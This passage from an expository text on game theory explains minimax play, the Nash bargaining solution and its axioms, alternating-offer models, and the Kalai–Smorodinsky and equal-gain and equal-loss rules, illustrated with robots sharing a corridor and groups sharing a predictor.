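Worst-case reasoning suits an agent whose opponent gains from its losses. The Alignment Forum post *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* defends it for that case but warns that the argument doesn't extend to other games or to more than two players, because other players are not generally trying to minimise the agent's reward.

Minimax play can do badly even when the agents have no conflict. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) describes an election in which two agents vote on which of them will lead a task, and both get nothing if their votes differ. Suppose both prefer agent 1, so each gets 3 if agent 1 leads and 1 if agent 2 does. An agent that votes for agent 1 with probability p expects 3p if the other votes for agent 1 and 1 − p if the other votes for agent 2. Minimax play therefore sets p = 1/4, which guarantees an expected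 payoff of 0.75. The agent mostly votes for the worse leader because an adversary would gain most by spoiling a vote for the better one. When both agents vote this way, each gets 0.75 on average instead of the 3 they would get by both voting for agent 1.

Tennenholtz nevertheless favours minimax strategies for software that acts among programs that may crash or behave irrationally. He proves that in two-player games with two actions each, no dominated actions and no ties, a randomised minimax strategy guarantees a player as much as it gets in some Nash equilibrium. With many agents sending messages over shared communication lines, an agent can guarantee 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff. The guarantee is attractive if an agent can't expect to do better than equilibrium. In the election, however, minimax only matches the equilibrium where both agents randomise and often disagree, and the payoff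 in both cases is only 0.75.

Sometimes an equilibrium strategy is riskier than a minimax strategy but has no higher expected payoff. In one example, player 1 has the same payoffs as in the zero-sum table, while player 2 gets 1 and 2 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row. The only equilibrium gives the players 1.5 and 1.6 on average, and their minimax strategies guarantee the same averages. But player 1's equilibrium strategy, which plays Top four times in five, would give it an average of only 0.4 if player 2 chose Right. Harsanyi thought that rational players should use their minimax strategies in such games, and Robert Aumann, another game theorist, saw little reason to do otherwise.

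Hargreaves Heap and Seven go further and construct games in which two minimax players do better than two equilibrium players. In this one, both players choose among x, y and z. The game is symmetric, so one payoff table covers both.

| Own choice | Other chooses x | Other chooses y | Other chooses z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst cases of x, y and z are 1, 3 and 4, so minimax players choose z and get 6 each. The only equilibrium without randomising is (y, y), which gives them 5 each. A player who foresaw z would do best to choose x and get 7, but the minimax player would then get 8. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that small changes to the payoffs preserve the advantage, although it cannot occur when both players have only two actions. Across all symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, neither kind of play does better overall.

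These results are evidence that worst-case play does not always harm the agent that uses it. They give much weaker support for minimax play among agents who can make agreements. In the same game, the players get 7 and 8 if one chooses x and the other z, which is better for both than 6 each. They could reach that outcome with a binding contract.

An agent needs to know only its own payoffs to play minimax, so it is a reasonable choice against a stranger, at least until the stranger's behaviour reveals more. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) built a learning algorithm, M-Qubed, that balances caution against optimism in repeated games. They prove that in the long run its average payoff is at least its security level, and that two copies of it approach the payoffs of the Nash bargaining solution. An agent can therefore secure this level in the long run without playing the minimax strategy in every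 round.

In *Multi-Agent Planning with Planning Graph*, Bui and Jamroga observe that plans which reach every goal against every possible opposition seldom exist, so a planner that requires one will often find no plan. They instead give each goal a weight and maximise the total weight that the planner can guarantee. For example, an agent with two pieces of cargo will guarantee the delivery of one if it can't guarantee both.

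*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, is a less pessimistic rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent's regret is the difference between the best payoff it could have had, given what the others did, and the payoff it got. Under this rule, each agent picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the election, voting for agent 1 risks a regret of 1 and voting for agent 2 risks a regret of 3, so agents that don't randomise both vote for agent 1 and get 3 each. If they can randomise, they vote for agent 1 three times in four and average 1.75 each, still more than the 0.75 from minimax play. The rule doesn't help the vendors. Going to the beach is best for each of them wherever the other goes, so it carries no regret, and they end up at (300, 100) again.

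## Nash bargaining: maximising the product of gains

Minimax play leaves the two vendors at (300, 100), although both would earn more if they served both places and took turns at the beach. Many schedules would achieve this, so the vendors have to agree on one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, among outcomes that leave no agent below it. If the vendors' disagreement point is (300, 100), the product is largest when they swap places every day. Vendor 1 then averages 420, a gain of 120, and vendor 2 averages 140, a gain of 40.

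In the corridor the disagreement point is (0, 0), so each robot's gain equals its payoff. When A gets x on the efficient edge, B gets 60 − x/2, and the product is

x(60 − x/2) = 60x − x²/2.

The slope of the product is 60 − x, which is zero at x = 60, so the solution is (60, 30). The robots can reach it with a lottery that lets A go first all day with probability 1/4 and has them take turns otherwise. The product there is 1,800, compared with 1,600 for either taking turns or the coin toss at (80, 20), and 0 for always letting A go first. A concedes 60, half of its largest possible gain, and B concedes 10, a quarter of its largest possible gain.

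### Four axioms and a proof

Nash arrived at the product of gains by asking what two rational bargainers should expect from a deal and writing down conditions that any answer should meet. These amount to four axioms.

1. *Pareto efficiency.* The solution is never an outcome that both agents could improve on.
2. *Symmetry.* If the agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
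3. *Scale invariance.* Changing the zero or the unit of an agent's utility does not change the agreement. Nash did not list this separately, because it follows from his treatment of utility.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some options disappear but the solution and the disagreement point remain, the solution stays the same.

The proof that only the product satisfies all four axioms begins by shifting the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). Some outcome has the largest product of utilities, because the feasible set is closed and bounded. No second outcome can tie with it, because a 50–50 lottery between the two would have a larger product than either.

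We can now choose units so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). For the corridor, we divide A's payoffs by 60 and B's by 30, which turns (40, 40) into (2/3, 4/3) and (120, 0) into (2, 0).

In these units, no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. Suppose a feasible pair (1 + a, 1 + b) did, so that a + b is greater than 0. A lottery that gives this pair with a small probability ε, and (1, 1) otherwise, has expected payoffs (1 + εa, 1 + εb). Their product is 1 + ε(a + b) + ε²ab, which is more than 1 when ε is small enough. But 1 is the largest feasible product, so no such pair exists.

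Nash then encloses the feasible set in a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side on the line where the payoffs add up to 2. If the whole square were feasible, symmetry would require equal payoffs and efficiency would require a point on that line, so the solution would be (1, 1). The feasible set is this square with some options removed. Since (1, 1) is still available, it is also the solution here, by independence. In the original units, it is (60, 30). The product rule meets all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

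The proof also implies that each agent gets at least half of its largest possible gain, because if the rescaled payoffs never add up to more than 2, no agent's ideal payoff is above 2. In the corridor, A gets exactly half.

### Units and unequal stakes

Multiplying B's utilities by four changed which plan had the largest sum. It does not change which plan has the largest product, because every product becomes four times as large.

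Logarithms help explain why the axioms lead to a product. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms, and changing the unit of an agent's utility only adds a constant to the logarithm of that agent's gain. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) use this in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* to show that a consistent, continuous ranking of outcomes that doesn't depend on units must be based on a weighted sum of these logarithms. The symmetry axiom makes the weights equal.

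The rule therefore compares percentage changes. At (60, 30), giving A two more units takes one from B, and each change is a thirtieth of what that robot has. Once the split has moved from there in either direction, moving it further would take a larger percentage from one robot than it gave the other.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4, and their sum would be 18 instead of 17. But handing it over reduces Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product rises from 56 to 60.

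The Nash solution does not depend on the units of each agent's payoffs, which seems less attractive when the stakes are very unequal. Suppose both owners measure payoffs in euros, and A's are a thousand times larger than before, so it earns 120,000 on a day when it goes first. The Nash solution is still the same lottery, which gives A 60,000 and B 30 on average. A gives up 60,000 so that B can have 30. A planner who owned both robots would find this absurd. It is easier to understand between separate owners, because B's owner can block the corridor however small its stake is. A side payment would avoid the waste, but the basic rule only chooses among payoffs feasible without one.

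The solution also depends on the disagreement point. If B's insurance pays 10 a day during a deadlock, the product becomes x(50 − x/2), and the solution moves to (50, 35). B gains 5 and A loses 10, even though the insurer pays nothing if they agree. Agents therefore have a reason to manipulate the disagreement point, a problem Nash later addressed in his theory of threats.

### Zeuthen's rule for the next concession

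The axioms describe an agreement but not how anyone reaches it. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed deriving a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. If the two derivations give the same outcome, each gives some support to the other.

The economist Frederik Zeuthen had already described a suitable procedure in 1930. Each side has an offer on the table and considers whether to accept the other's offer or insist on its own, at the risk that talks break down. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, set out the calculation. Suppose A would get x_A from its own offer and x_B from B's, and nothing if talks fail. If p is the chance that B walks out, A should insist as long as (1 − p)x_A is greater than x_B. The highest risk A can accept is therefore

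(x_A − x_B)/x_A.

B has a corresponding limit, and the side with the *lower* limit makes the next concession.

Suppose A offers (100, 10) and B offers (40, 40). A can accept a risk of up to (100 − 40)/100 = 0.6, and B can accept up to (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75, so A has to concede. If A moves to (76, 22), the limits become 0.47 for A and 0.45 for B, so B has to concede. B might then offer (46, 37), after which A has to concede again.

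The products of these four offers are 1,000, 1,600, 1,672 and 1,702. Algebra shows that A's limit is lower than B's exactly when A's offer has the smaller product, so each concession has to raise the conceding side's product above the other's. The offers approach (60, 30). Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, restated Zeuthen's theory in modern terms. Harsanyi showed that it leads to Nash's outcome, as Bishop (1964) reports in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*.

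It is less clear why anyone would bargain like this. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that the bargainers almost perversely ignore the concessions they have just seen and keep treating total surrender as the only alternative to a breakdown. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, shows that the result can also change greatly, depending on how optimistic the two sides are, if they differ even slightly on how much they would lose by disagreeing.

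Dias and Vetschera partly fix this by letting each side expect a compromise between the two offers. A confident negotiator expects the compromise to be close to its own offer. If both sides are equally confident and their utilities are concave, the offers still converge on the Nash solution, so convergence doesn't require negotiators to consider only total surrender.

### Alternating offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) derives the concessions from self-interest. Two players take turns to propose a division, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer one period later. There is no final round, but both players lose by delaying. Rubinstein looks for a *perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's plan is in its own interest at every stage, including stages the players never reach. This rules out bluffs, because a player will ignore the other's claim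 that an offer is final unless the other would want to stop bargaining if it were rejected.

In the corridor, let δ be the discount factor for one period. Suppose A's standing proposal is (u₁, u₂) and B's is (v₁, v₂). Each player offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

v₁ = δu₁ and u₂ = δv₂.

Both proposals lie on the efficient edge, so the equations give u₁ = 120/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, A proposes about (63.2, 28.4) and B would propose about (56.8, 31.6). If A proposes first, B accepts at once. With δ = 0.99, A's proposal is about (60.3, 29.8).

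The two equations imply that u₁u₂ = δu₁v₂ = v₁v₂, so both proposals have the same Nash product of gains. As the loss from delay shrinks, the proposals move together along the edge towards the point where the product is largest, because two outcomes with equal products can meet only there. The advantage of proposing first also disappears.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the same limit arises when the pressure to agree comes from a small risk that talks break down after each refusal. This version is closer to Nash's theory because his utilities measure attitudes to risk, not time.

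The procedure also helps determine which payoffs belong in the disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish what the parties receive during an impasse from what a party could get by leaving. B's insurance pays while the deadlock lasts, so it belongs in the disagreement point, and B gets 35. Suppose B's owner had no insurance but could lease the robot to another warehouse for 10 a day. Leaving for 10 is not a credible threat when staying brings 30, so the lease offer would not change the split. If the lease paid 35, B would get exactly 35 and A would get 50.

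This model supports the Nash solution only under certain conditions. If each player loses a fixed amount per round instead of a percentage, Rubinstein finds that the player who loses less gets the whole pie when it proposes first. The argument also doesn't extend easily to more than two agents, although Nash's product does. Binmore and colleagues describe an example in which three players take turns to propose and must all agree, and *every* division is a possible equilibrium outcome for any δ of at least 1/2.

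### Patience and power as exponents

Dropping the symmetry axiom allows a *weighted* Nash solution, which maximises

(A's gain)^α × (B's gain)^(1−α),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor, the maximum is at (120α, 60(1 − α)) as long as α is at least 1/3. Below that, B already has its ideal payoff, so the solution stays at (40, 40).

With alternating offers, the exponents depend on how patient the players are. If the players discount the future at different rates, the limit is a weighted Nash solution in which each player's exponent is proportional to 1 divided by its discount rate. If B is twice as impatient as A, α = 2/3 and the outcome is (80, 20), the same as the coin toss. If A is twice as impatient as B, α = 1/3 and the robots take turns. When the risk of a breakdown matters much more than impatience, the exponents are nearly equal.

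Other models explain the exponents differently. In Dias and Vetschera's extension of Zeuthen's procedure, the exponents are proportional to the negotiators' confidence. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) starts from the psychological finding that people notice a change only if it is large enough in proportion to what they already have. In this model, a negotiator who notices smaller proportional changes gets a larger exponent.

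Risk aversion can have a similar effect even when the parties have equal power. In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, two risk-neutral parties maximise t(1 − t) and agree on t = 1/2. If the candidate's utility is √t, the product becomes √t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/3. The candidate gives up part of the tariff because it is more averse to the risk of ending up with nothing.

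Exponents are useful only if something other than the agreement determines them, because any efficient point in the corridor where both robots gain is the weighted solution for some α. An analyst who chooses α after seeing the outcome can fit any such point. To make a testable prediction, the analyst can set α from the parties' measured discount rates.

### Do the unused options matter?

Nash's fourth axiom has attracted the most criticism. Suppose a new safety rule prevents A from going first on more than one day in four. This removes every outcome that gives A more than 60. Since (60, 30) is still available, it remains the Nash solution. Before the rule, A conceded half of its largest possible gain under this solution. Now A concedes nothing, while B still gives up 10 of its possible 40.

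The deleted options seem to have given A bargaining power. Before they were deleted, A's owner could say that A was giving up a claim to 120 and expect something in return. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson, who asks of an agent that loses options in this way, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, use different axioms to derive a solution that does respond to such losses.

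Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two rational people would agree that (60, 30) is fair when every outcome is available, they should also be willing to promise not to pursue certain others. That promise reduces their situation to the smaller problem, which should therefore have the same solution. The argument is not entirely convincing, because people who have already settled on (60, 30) lose nothing by such a promise, whereas an outside rule that removes the options before anyone has agreed could still change what each side feels entitled to ask for.

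Alternating offers provide a better defence. With the safety rule in place and δ = 0.9, A can open with (60, 30). B will accept, because refusing and making its own best proposal next period would be worth only 29.7. If B opens, it has to offer A 54, compared with 56.8 before the rule. So the rule hurts A a little when delay reduces the value of an agreement, but the effect vanishes as δ approaches 1. Losing (120, 0) matters little to A because B would never have accepted it, and A's power came from its ability to refuse and make a counter-offer, which it still has.

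This supports the axiom as a prediction about patient bargainers who see through bluffs. It gives the axiom less support as a rule for an arbitrator who thinks fairness depends on how much each side gives up. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, points out that the criticism also loses its force if the group already has a fixed measure of welfare. Options that score lower on that measure are then irrelevant in the ordinary sense. But a group with such a measure has less reason to accept scale invariance, another of Nash's axioms.

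Nakamura also studies a weaker version of the axiom, which applies only if the agents' ideal payoffs are equal both before and after the deletion. Since units are arbitrary, this means that the deletion must reduce every agent's ideal payoff by the same proportion. The safety rule halves A's ideal payoff and leaves B's at 40, so the weaker axiom does not apply, and the solution could change. Together with the standard axioms, the weaker axiom permits a family of rules ranging from Nash's to Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

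When a rule can select several outcomes at once, independence also requires that if one of them is still selected after new options appear, the others are too. Nakada and Nakamura also argue against this requirement. Suppose a group cannot decide between an equal outcome and an unequal one with a higher total, and then finds an option that improves on the equal outcome for everyone. It seems reasonable to drop the old equal outcome and keep the unequal one. Nakada and Nakamura weaken the requirement and obtain rules that may select several outcomes, always including those of some weighted Nash solution. Such a rule suits a group that has not decided how to weigh equality against the total, although someone must still make the final choice.

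### A lottery that ranks above both its results

Another criticism, which Peitler has made since 2023, is that the Nash solution treats lotteries in a way that no expected-utility maximiser would. In the corridor example, the robots have three plans if they cannot use lotteries. Taking turns has a product of 1,600 and the other two have products of zero, so the rule selects taking turns. If lotteries are allowed, it instead selects a gamble between taking turns and letting A go first. It therefore ranks the gamble above taking turns, even though the gamble's only other possible result is a plan with a product of zero.

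Peitler turns this into an axiom, *no benefit of randomisation*, which requires that a rule must still select whatever it selected without lotteries when lotteries become available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in the form that covers cases without lotteries, also violates this axiom. A second axiom requires a rule that selects two outcomes to select every lottery between them too, so that randomising does no harm either.

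For two agents, the proof that these axioms lead to relative utilitarianism resembles Nash's. The utilities are first rescaled so that both ideal payoffs are 1. In a symmetric problem whose only efficient outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1), efficiency and symmetry require the rule to select both. The two lottery axioms then require it to select every lottery between them as well, and these lotteries form the whole edge where the payoffs sum to 1 + x.

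Take any other problem with the same ideal payoffs, and choose x so that its largest sum is 1 + x. This problem fits inside the symmetric one. Because the ideal payoffs are the same, a weak form of independence applies and requires the rule to select exactly the outcomes with the largest sum, which in the corridor means taking turns.

The Nash solution satisfies every axiom in Peitler's theorem except the one about the benefit of randomisation, so the choice between the two rules depends on that axiom. Many people reject the axiom because they think a fair lottery is valuable in itself.

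Peitler offers three explanations for the appeal of a coin toss between equal claims, all of which expected-utility theory allows. First, people may care about the procedure. If so, a public toss is a different and better outcome for both parties, their utilities should reflect that, and the proper test is a toss in secret. Second, a coin is a natural way to break a tie. Third, it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a favourite. Peitler adds that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one party in over 94.5 per cent of its cases. This is weak evidence, because one side probably has the better case in most disputes, and lotteries seem most appropriate when neither does.

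Peitler's view is harder to defend in a near-tie. Suppose that giving an item to B also creates a 1 per cent chance that a second one turns up for A. The payoffs to A and B are (1, 0) if A gets the item and (0.01, 1) if B does. Relative utilitarianism always gives it to B, because the payoffs then add up to 1.01 rather than 1. The Nash solution is close to an even lottery. Anyone who thinks A's claim is still nearly as good as B's will find it odd that A should lose almost its entire chance over such a small difference. The tie-breaking explanation no longer applies, because there is no tie.

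The objection is strongest against an arbitrator or planner who claims to choose the best outcome for the group. Two bargainers who settle on a lottery make no such claim, and each can satisfy the axioms of expected utility while accepting the gamble as the best deal the other will agree to. Nash allowed that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains.

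## Equal gains, equal concessions, and what each agent gives up

At the Nash solution of the corridor, (60, 30), both owners can complain. B's owner can object that A gains twice as much, and A's owner can object that A gives up 60 while B gives up only 10. A rule can answer one of these complaints by making the gains or the concessions equal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes equality of gain and equality of sacrifice as two reasonable notions of fairness that usually recommend different outcomes. In the corridor, equal gains lead to (40, 40) and equal concessions to (93.3, 13.3).

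### Equal gains

The *egalitarian rule* maximises the smallest gain. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the robots gain equally where x = y, which meets the efficient edge, y = 60 − x/2, at (40, 40). The robots reach this point by taking turns. A gives up 80 of a possible 120 and B gives up nothing, because the rule depends only on what each robot gains, not on the most it could have gained.

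The main attraction of the equal-gains rule is that extra options hurt nobody. Equal-gain outcomes lie on a line that rises from the disagreement point. If new joint plans appear and the disagreement point stays where it is, the agreement cannot move back down this line. Two owners considering widening the corridor can therefore both support the work without worrying that it will leave them worse off in the next agreement. Ehud Kalai's 1977 argument for the rule rests on this property, called *strong monotonicity*.

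Equal gains are not always possible without waste. If an insurer pays B 10 during a deadlock, B's gain is y − 10, so equal gains would require B to get 10 more than A. No agreement between the robots gives that difference unless A throws away 10, which would produce (30, 40). Maximising the smallest gain avoids this waste by selecting (40, 40), with gains of 40 for A and 30 for B, but it gives up strong monotonicity to do so. If a new plan with payoffs (35, 45) became available, the rule would select it because both robots would gain 35, and A would lose 5 compared with the earlier agreement.

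The egalitarian rule also needs a common unit, but not a common zero, because it measures gains from the disagreement point. Multiplying B's utilities by four moves the agreement from taking turns to the coin toss, which is worth (80, 20) in the original units. B's gains now appear larger, so equalising them requires giving more to A. An owner therefore benefits from understating the robot's gains under this rule, whereas maximising the sum rewards exaggerating them.

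### Equal relative concessions

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. On a graph, it is the furthest feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the pair of ideal payoffs. For the corridor, this line runs from (0, 0) to (120, 40), so its equation is y = x/3. It meets the frontier y = 60 − x/2 at (72, 24), which the robots can reach by taking turns on three days out of five and letting A go first on the other two. Each robot gets 60 per cent of its ideal payoff and gives up 40 per cent, so A concedes 48 and B concedes 16. Changing the units of either robot's payoffs doesn't change this schedule.

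The philosopher David Gauthier reached the same outcome by comparing concessions. As Radzvilas (2017) explains in *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution and the Ordinal Interpretation of Gauthier's Arbitration*, Gauthier recommends in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) the agreement that minimises the largest relative concession. An agent's relative concession is 1 minus its relative gain, so this is the same as maximising the smallest relative gain. With two agents on an efficient edge, reducing one agent's concession increases the other's, so the larger concession is smallest where the two are equal. A concedes 50 per cent at the Nash solution, and B concedes 50 per cent at the coin toss. At (72, 24), neither concedes more than 40 per cent.

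Radzvilas adapts the idea to agents who know only how each of them ranks the possible agreements. An agent's concession is the number of agreements it would have preferred to the chosen one. When two people divide five pieces of pie, the concessions are closest at 3–2 and at 2–3, so the rule does not determine which to choose. The method needs no utilities, but its result depends on how someone draws up the list of agreements. Splitting one plan into several near-copies makes an agent that prefers it to the chosen agreement appear to concede more.

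Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence with *monotonicity*. In the simplified form Nalebuff uses in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, monotonicity requires that neither agent loses when new options appear but the disagreement point and the ideal payoffs stay the same.

The Nash solution violates this axiom. Suppose the owners think of a plan in which A has the corridor until noon, with payoffs (90, 25). This improves on the old edge, where B would get only 15 if A got 90. Yet the Nash solution moves from (60, 30) to about (86.7, 26), so B loses 4, and B's owner would have a reason not to mention the plan. B loses because each unit A gains now takes less from B than before, so the product of the payoffs is highest at a point where A gets more and B gets less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves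 from (72, 24) to about (82.1, 27.4), which makes both robots better off.

A short proof shows that the four axioms lead to a single rule. We rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and both ideal payoffs are 1. In the corridor, the best outcome with equal payoffs is then (0.6, 0.6). A smaller problem contains only this outcome, each robot's dictatorship at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the deadlock, and whatever lies between them. This problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require (0.6, 0.6). The full problem contains the smaller one and has the same ideal payoffs, so by monotonicity both robots must still get at least 0.6, and (0.6, 0.6) is the only feasible outcome that gives them this.

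Since independence leads only to the Nash solution and monotonicity only to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, no rule for two agents can satisfy both along with the other three axioms. The noon plan is a good argument for monotonicity, but monotonicity protects agents only while the ideal payoffs stay the same. Under the safety rule that stops A from going first on more than one day in four, A's ideal payoff is 60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (51.4, 34.3). If the owners lift the safety rule, the solution returns to (72, 24) and B loses about 10. Critics of Nash wanted A to lose something when its best options disappeared, but any rule that does this must also make B lose something when those options return.

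Because the solution depends on ideal payoffs, owners have a reason to exaggerate them. If A's owner claims that a full day in the corridor is worth 140 instead of 120, the solution lets A go first slightly more often, and A's true average rises from 72 to about 73.3. The incentive is weak here. Under relative utilitarianism, A's owner had the opposite incentive, to understate the payoff.

### Equal absolute concessions

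The *equal-loss rule* chooses the best outcome at which all agents concede the same amount. For the corridor this means 120 − x = 40 − y. Solving this with y = 60 − x/2 gives x = 93.3 and y = 13.3, so the robots take turns on one day in three. Each concedes 26.7, which is 22 per cent of A's largest possible gain and 67 per cent of B's.

Requiring equal losses in euros can seem unfair when one agent has much less to lose, because that agent may keep very little of its stake while an agent with a large stake keeps most of it. The rule also rewards exaggeration. If B's owner multiplies B's utilities by four, B's payoff in the original units doubles to 26.7, because each day of waiting now looks like a larger sacrifice.

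With two agents, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always lies between equal gains and equal concessions. At (72, 24), A gains three times as much as B, so equalising the gains would give B more. A also concedes three times as much as B, so equalising the concessions would give A more. The same reasoning applies whenever the ideal gains differ, because each agent receives the same fraction of its ideal gain, so the agent with the larger ideal gain both gains more and concedes more. Rachmilevitch reports that no other scale-invariant rule for two agents lies between equal gains and equal concessions in every problem.

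### Three or more agents

Suppose robots A and B compete for a charger, and robot C can work all day whichever of them gets it. The two possible plans give A, B and C payoffs of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so each robot's ideal payoff is 1. If A and B share the charger equally, each gets at most 1/2. Giving all three robots the same fraction of their ideal payoff would therefore limit C to 1/2, although C could get 1 without reducing the payoff of A or B.

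An efficient rule has to give C its full payoff of 1. Now suppose a third plan becomes available that charges A and B but not C, with payoffs (1, 1, 0). The three robots are now interchangeable, so an efficient and symmetric rule gives each 2/3. C loses a third of its payoff, even though the robots have more options, the same ideal payoffs and the same disagreement point. So with as few as three agents, efficiency and symmetry are incompatible with monotonicity. Alvin Roth published this impossibility result in 1979.

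Haruo Imai's 1983 fix keeps efficiency but weakens monotonicity. It maximises the smallest relative gain first, then the second smallest without reducing the smallest, and so on. This gives payoffs of (1/2, 1/2, 1) before the third plan is added and 2/3 each afterwards. Minimising the largest relative concession, as Gauthier proposed, does not determine C's payoff before the third plan is added, because any payoff of at least 1/2 for C leaves the largest concession unchanged.

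Sometimes no individually rational outcome satisfies the equal-loss rule. Suppose three robots can work only one at a time, and a full day's work is worth 100 to each of the first two and 1 to the third. The first two must concede at least 100 between them, or at least 50 each if they concede equally, but the third cannot concede more than 1 without falling below its disagreement payoff. The nearest substitute, minimising the largest concession, gives payoffs of (50, 50, 0).

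### Groups that share one predictor

Equal gains, equal losses and equal fractions also correspond to methods in machine learning, where one predictor often has to serve several groups of people, such as borrowers with long and short credit histories. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats the groups as bargainers. The disagreement point is each group's error under a simple baseline predictor, and a group's gain is the reduction in its error from that baseline. Its ideal payoff comes from the best predictor for that group alone. A common method minimises the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is its error minus the lowest error it could have had. This regret is the group's concession, so the method is the equal-loss rule. It compares groups with one another, unlike the minimax regret of a single uncertain agent.

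In the worked example, the predictor multiplies a person's data by a number θ. The best value is 2 for the first group and 7 for the second, and the baseline is θ = 0. A group's gain is the reduction in its average squared error from the baseline, which is at most 4 for the first group and 49 for the second. At a given θ, the groups fall short of these maximum gains by (θ − 2)² and (θ − 7)², respectively.

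Minimax regret chooses θ = 4.5, where each group's improvement is 6.25 below its maximum. The second group still gets 87 per cent of its possible improvement. The first could gain at most 4, so it ends up worse off than under the baseline, with a relative improvement of −56 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice is θ = 28/9, or about 3.1, and gives both groups 69 per cent. If the two groups count equally, the total reduction in error is 36.6 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, about 10 per cent less than the 40.5 under minimax regret.

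The harm to the first group comes partly from how Han and colleagues measure the ideal. They use a gain of 49 for the second group, which it reaches at θ = 7, where the first group is far below its baseline. The ideal payoffs in the corridor counted only individually rational outcomes, a restriction Nalebuff argues for because the other party would reject any others. With this restriction, the second group's ideal gain is 40, at θ = 4. The equal-loss rule then chooses θ = 3.6, which gives the first group 36 per cent of its possible improvement and the second 94 per cent. The split is still very uneven, but neither group is worse off than under the baseline.

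Han and colleagues also recommend the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because, they say, a richer class of predictors never hurts any group under it. This is true only if each group's ideal stays the same, as lifting the safety rule in the corridor showed. A richer class often improves the best predictor for one group more than for another, and the second group may then lose.

### Counting gains or counting sacrifices

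In one of Nalebuff's own negotiations, each side appealed to the version of equality that favoured it, either equal gains or equal losses. A company 2,000 times the size of Nalebuff's could buy ingredients more cheaply, so a deal between the two firms would save $5 million. The larger company asked for $4 million of the savings, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, giving up $4 million should be easy.

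Nash's axioms do not settle this, because they can be applied to sacrifices as well as to gains. Nalebuff shows this with two people who divide a serving of broccoli, one of whom is full after two thirds of it. Once each ideal payoff is rescaled to 1, this is exactly the corridor problem. Applied to gains in the corridor, the axioms give (60, 30). Applying them to sacrifices starts with doubling B's units, so that A loses 80 and B nothing if they take turns, while B loses 80 and A nothing if A goes first. The efficient edge is now symmetric when measured from the ideal payoffs, so equal sacrifices lead to its midpoint, which is the coin toss at (80, 20) in the original units. A therefore gets 20 more if the owners count sacrifices instead of gains.

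The weak step in this argument is adding options that B would refuse, in which B gives up more than its entire stake. These options are needed to make the whole set of sacrifices symmetric, and not just its efficient edge. Nalebuff therefore limits Nash's independence axiom to options that leave nobody below the disagreement point or above their ideal payoff. Any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that satisfies this weaker axiom and a continuity condition, and gives the same answer from both perspectives, must lie between relative utilitarianism and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the corridor that means between (40, 40) and (72, 24), which rules out the coin toss.

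The rules at both ends of this range pass Nalebuff's test, because each gives the same outcome whether it is applied to relative gains or relative concessions. The Nash solution fails the test, although it lies inside the range in the corridor.

How much the test matters depends on what the rule is for. Nalebuff grants that the two perspectives differ in one respect, because talks can end at the disagreement point, but the agents can seldom all get their ideal payoffs. B's owner can threaten a deadlock, but nobody can threaten to bring about (120, 40). Gains over the deadlock therefore seem more relevant when two owners bargain by making and refusing offers. An arbitrator who has to justify a decision to both sides has more reason to want one that stays the same whether the rule measures gains or concessions.

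Experiments have not settled which perspective people prefer, and Nalebuff cites results on both sides. In one game from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, eight of nine agreements were at or near equal gains. In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen report an earlier experiment with thirty pairs. The results supported Nash's symmetry and independence axioms, but the subjects constantly violated scale invariance. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their own utility with the other person's whenever they can. If so, rules that ignore units may describe human bargaining poorly when the parties can see what each side is getting.

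### What each rule costs in the corridor

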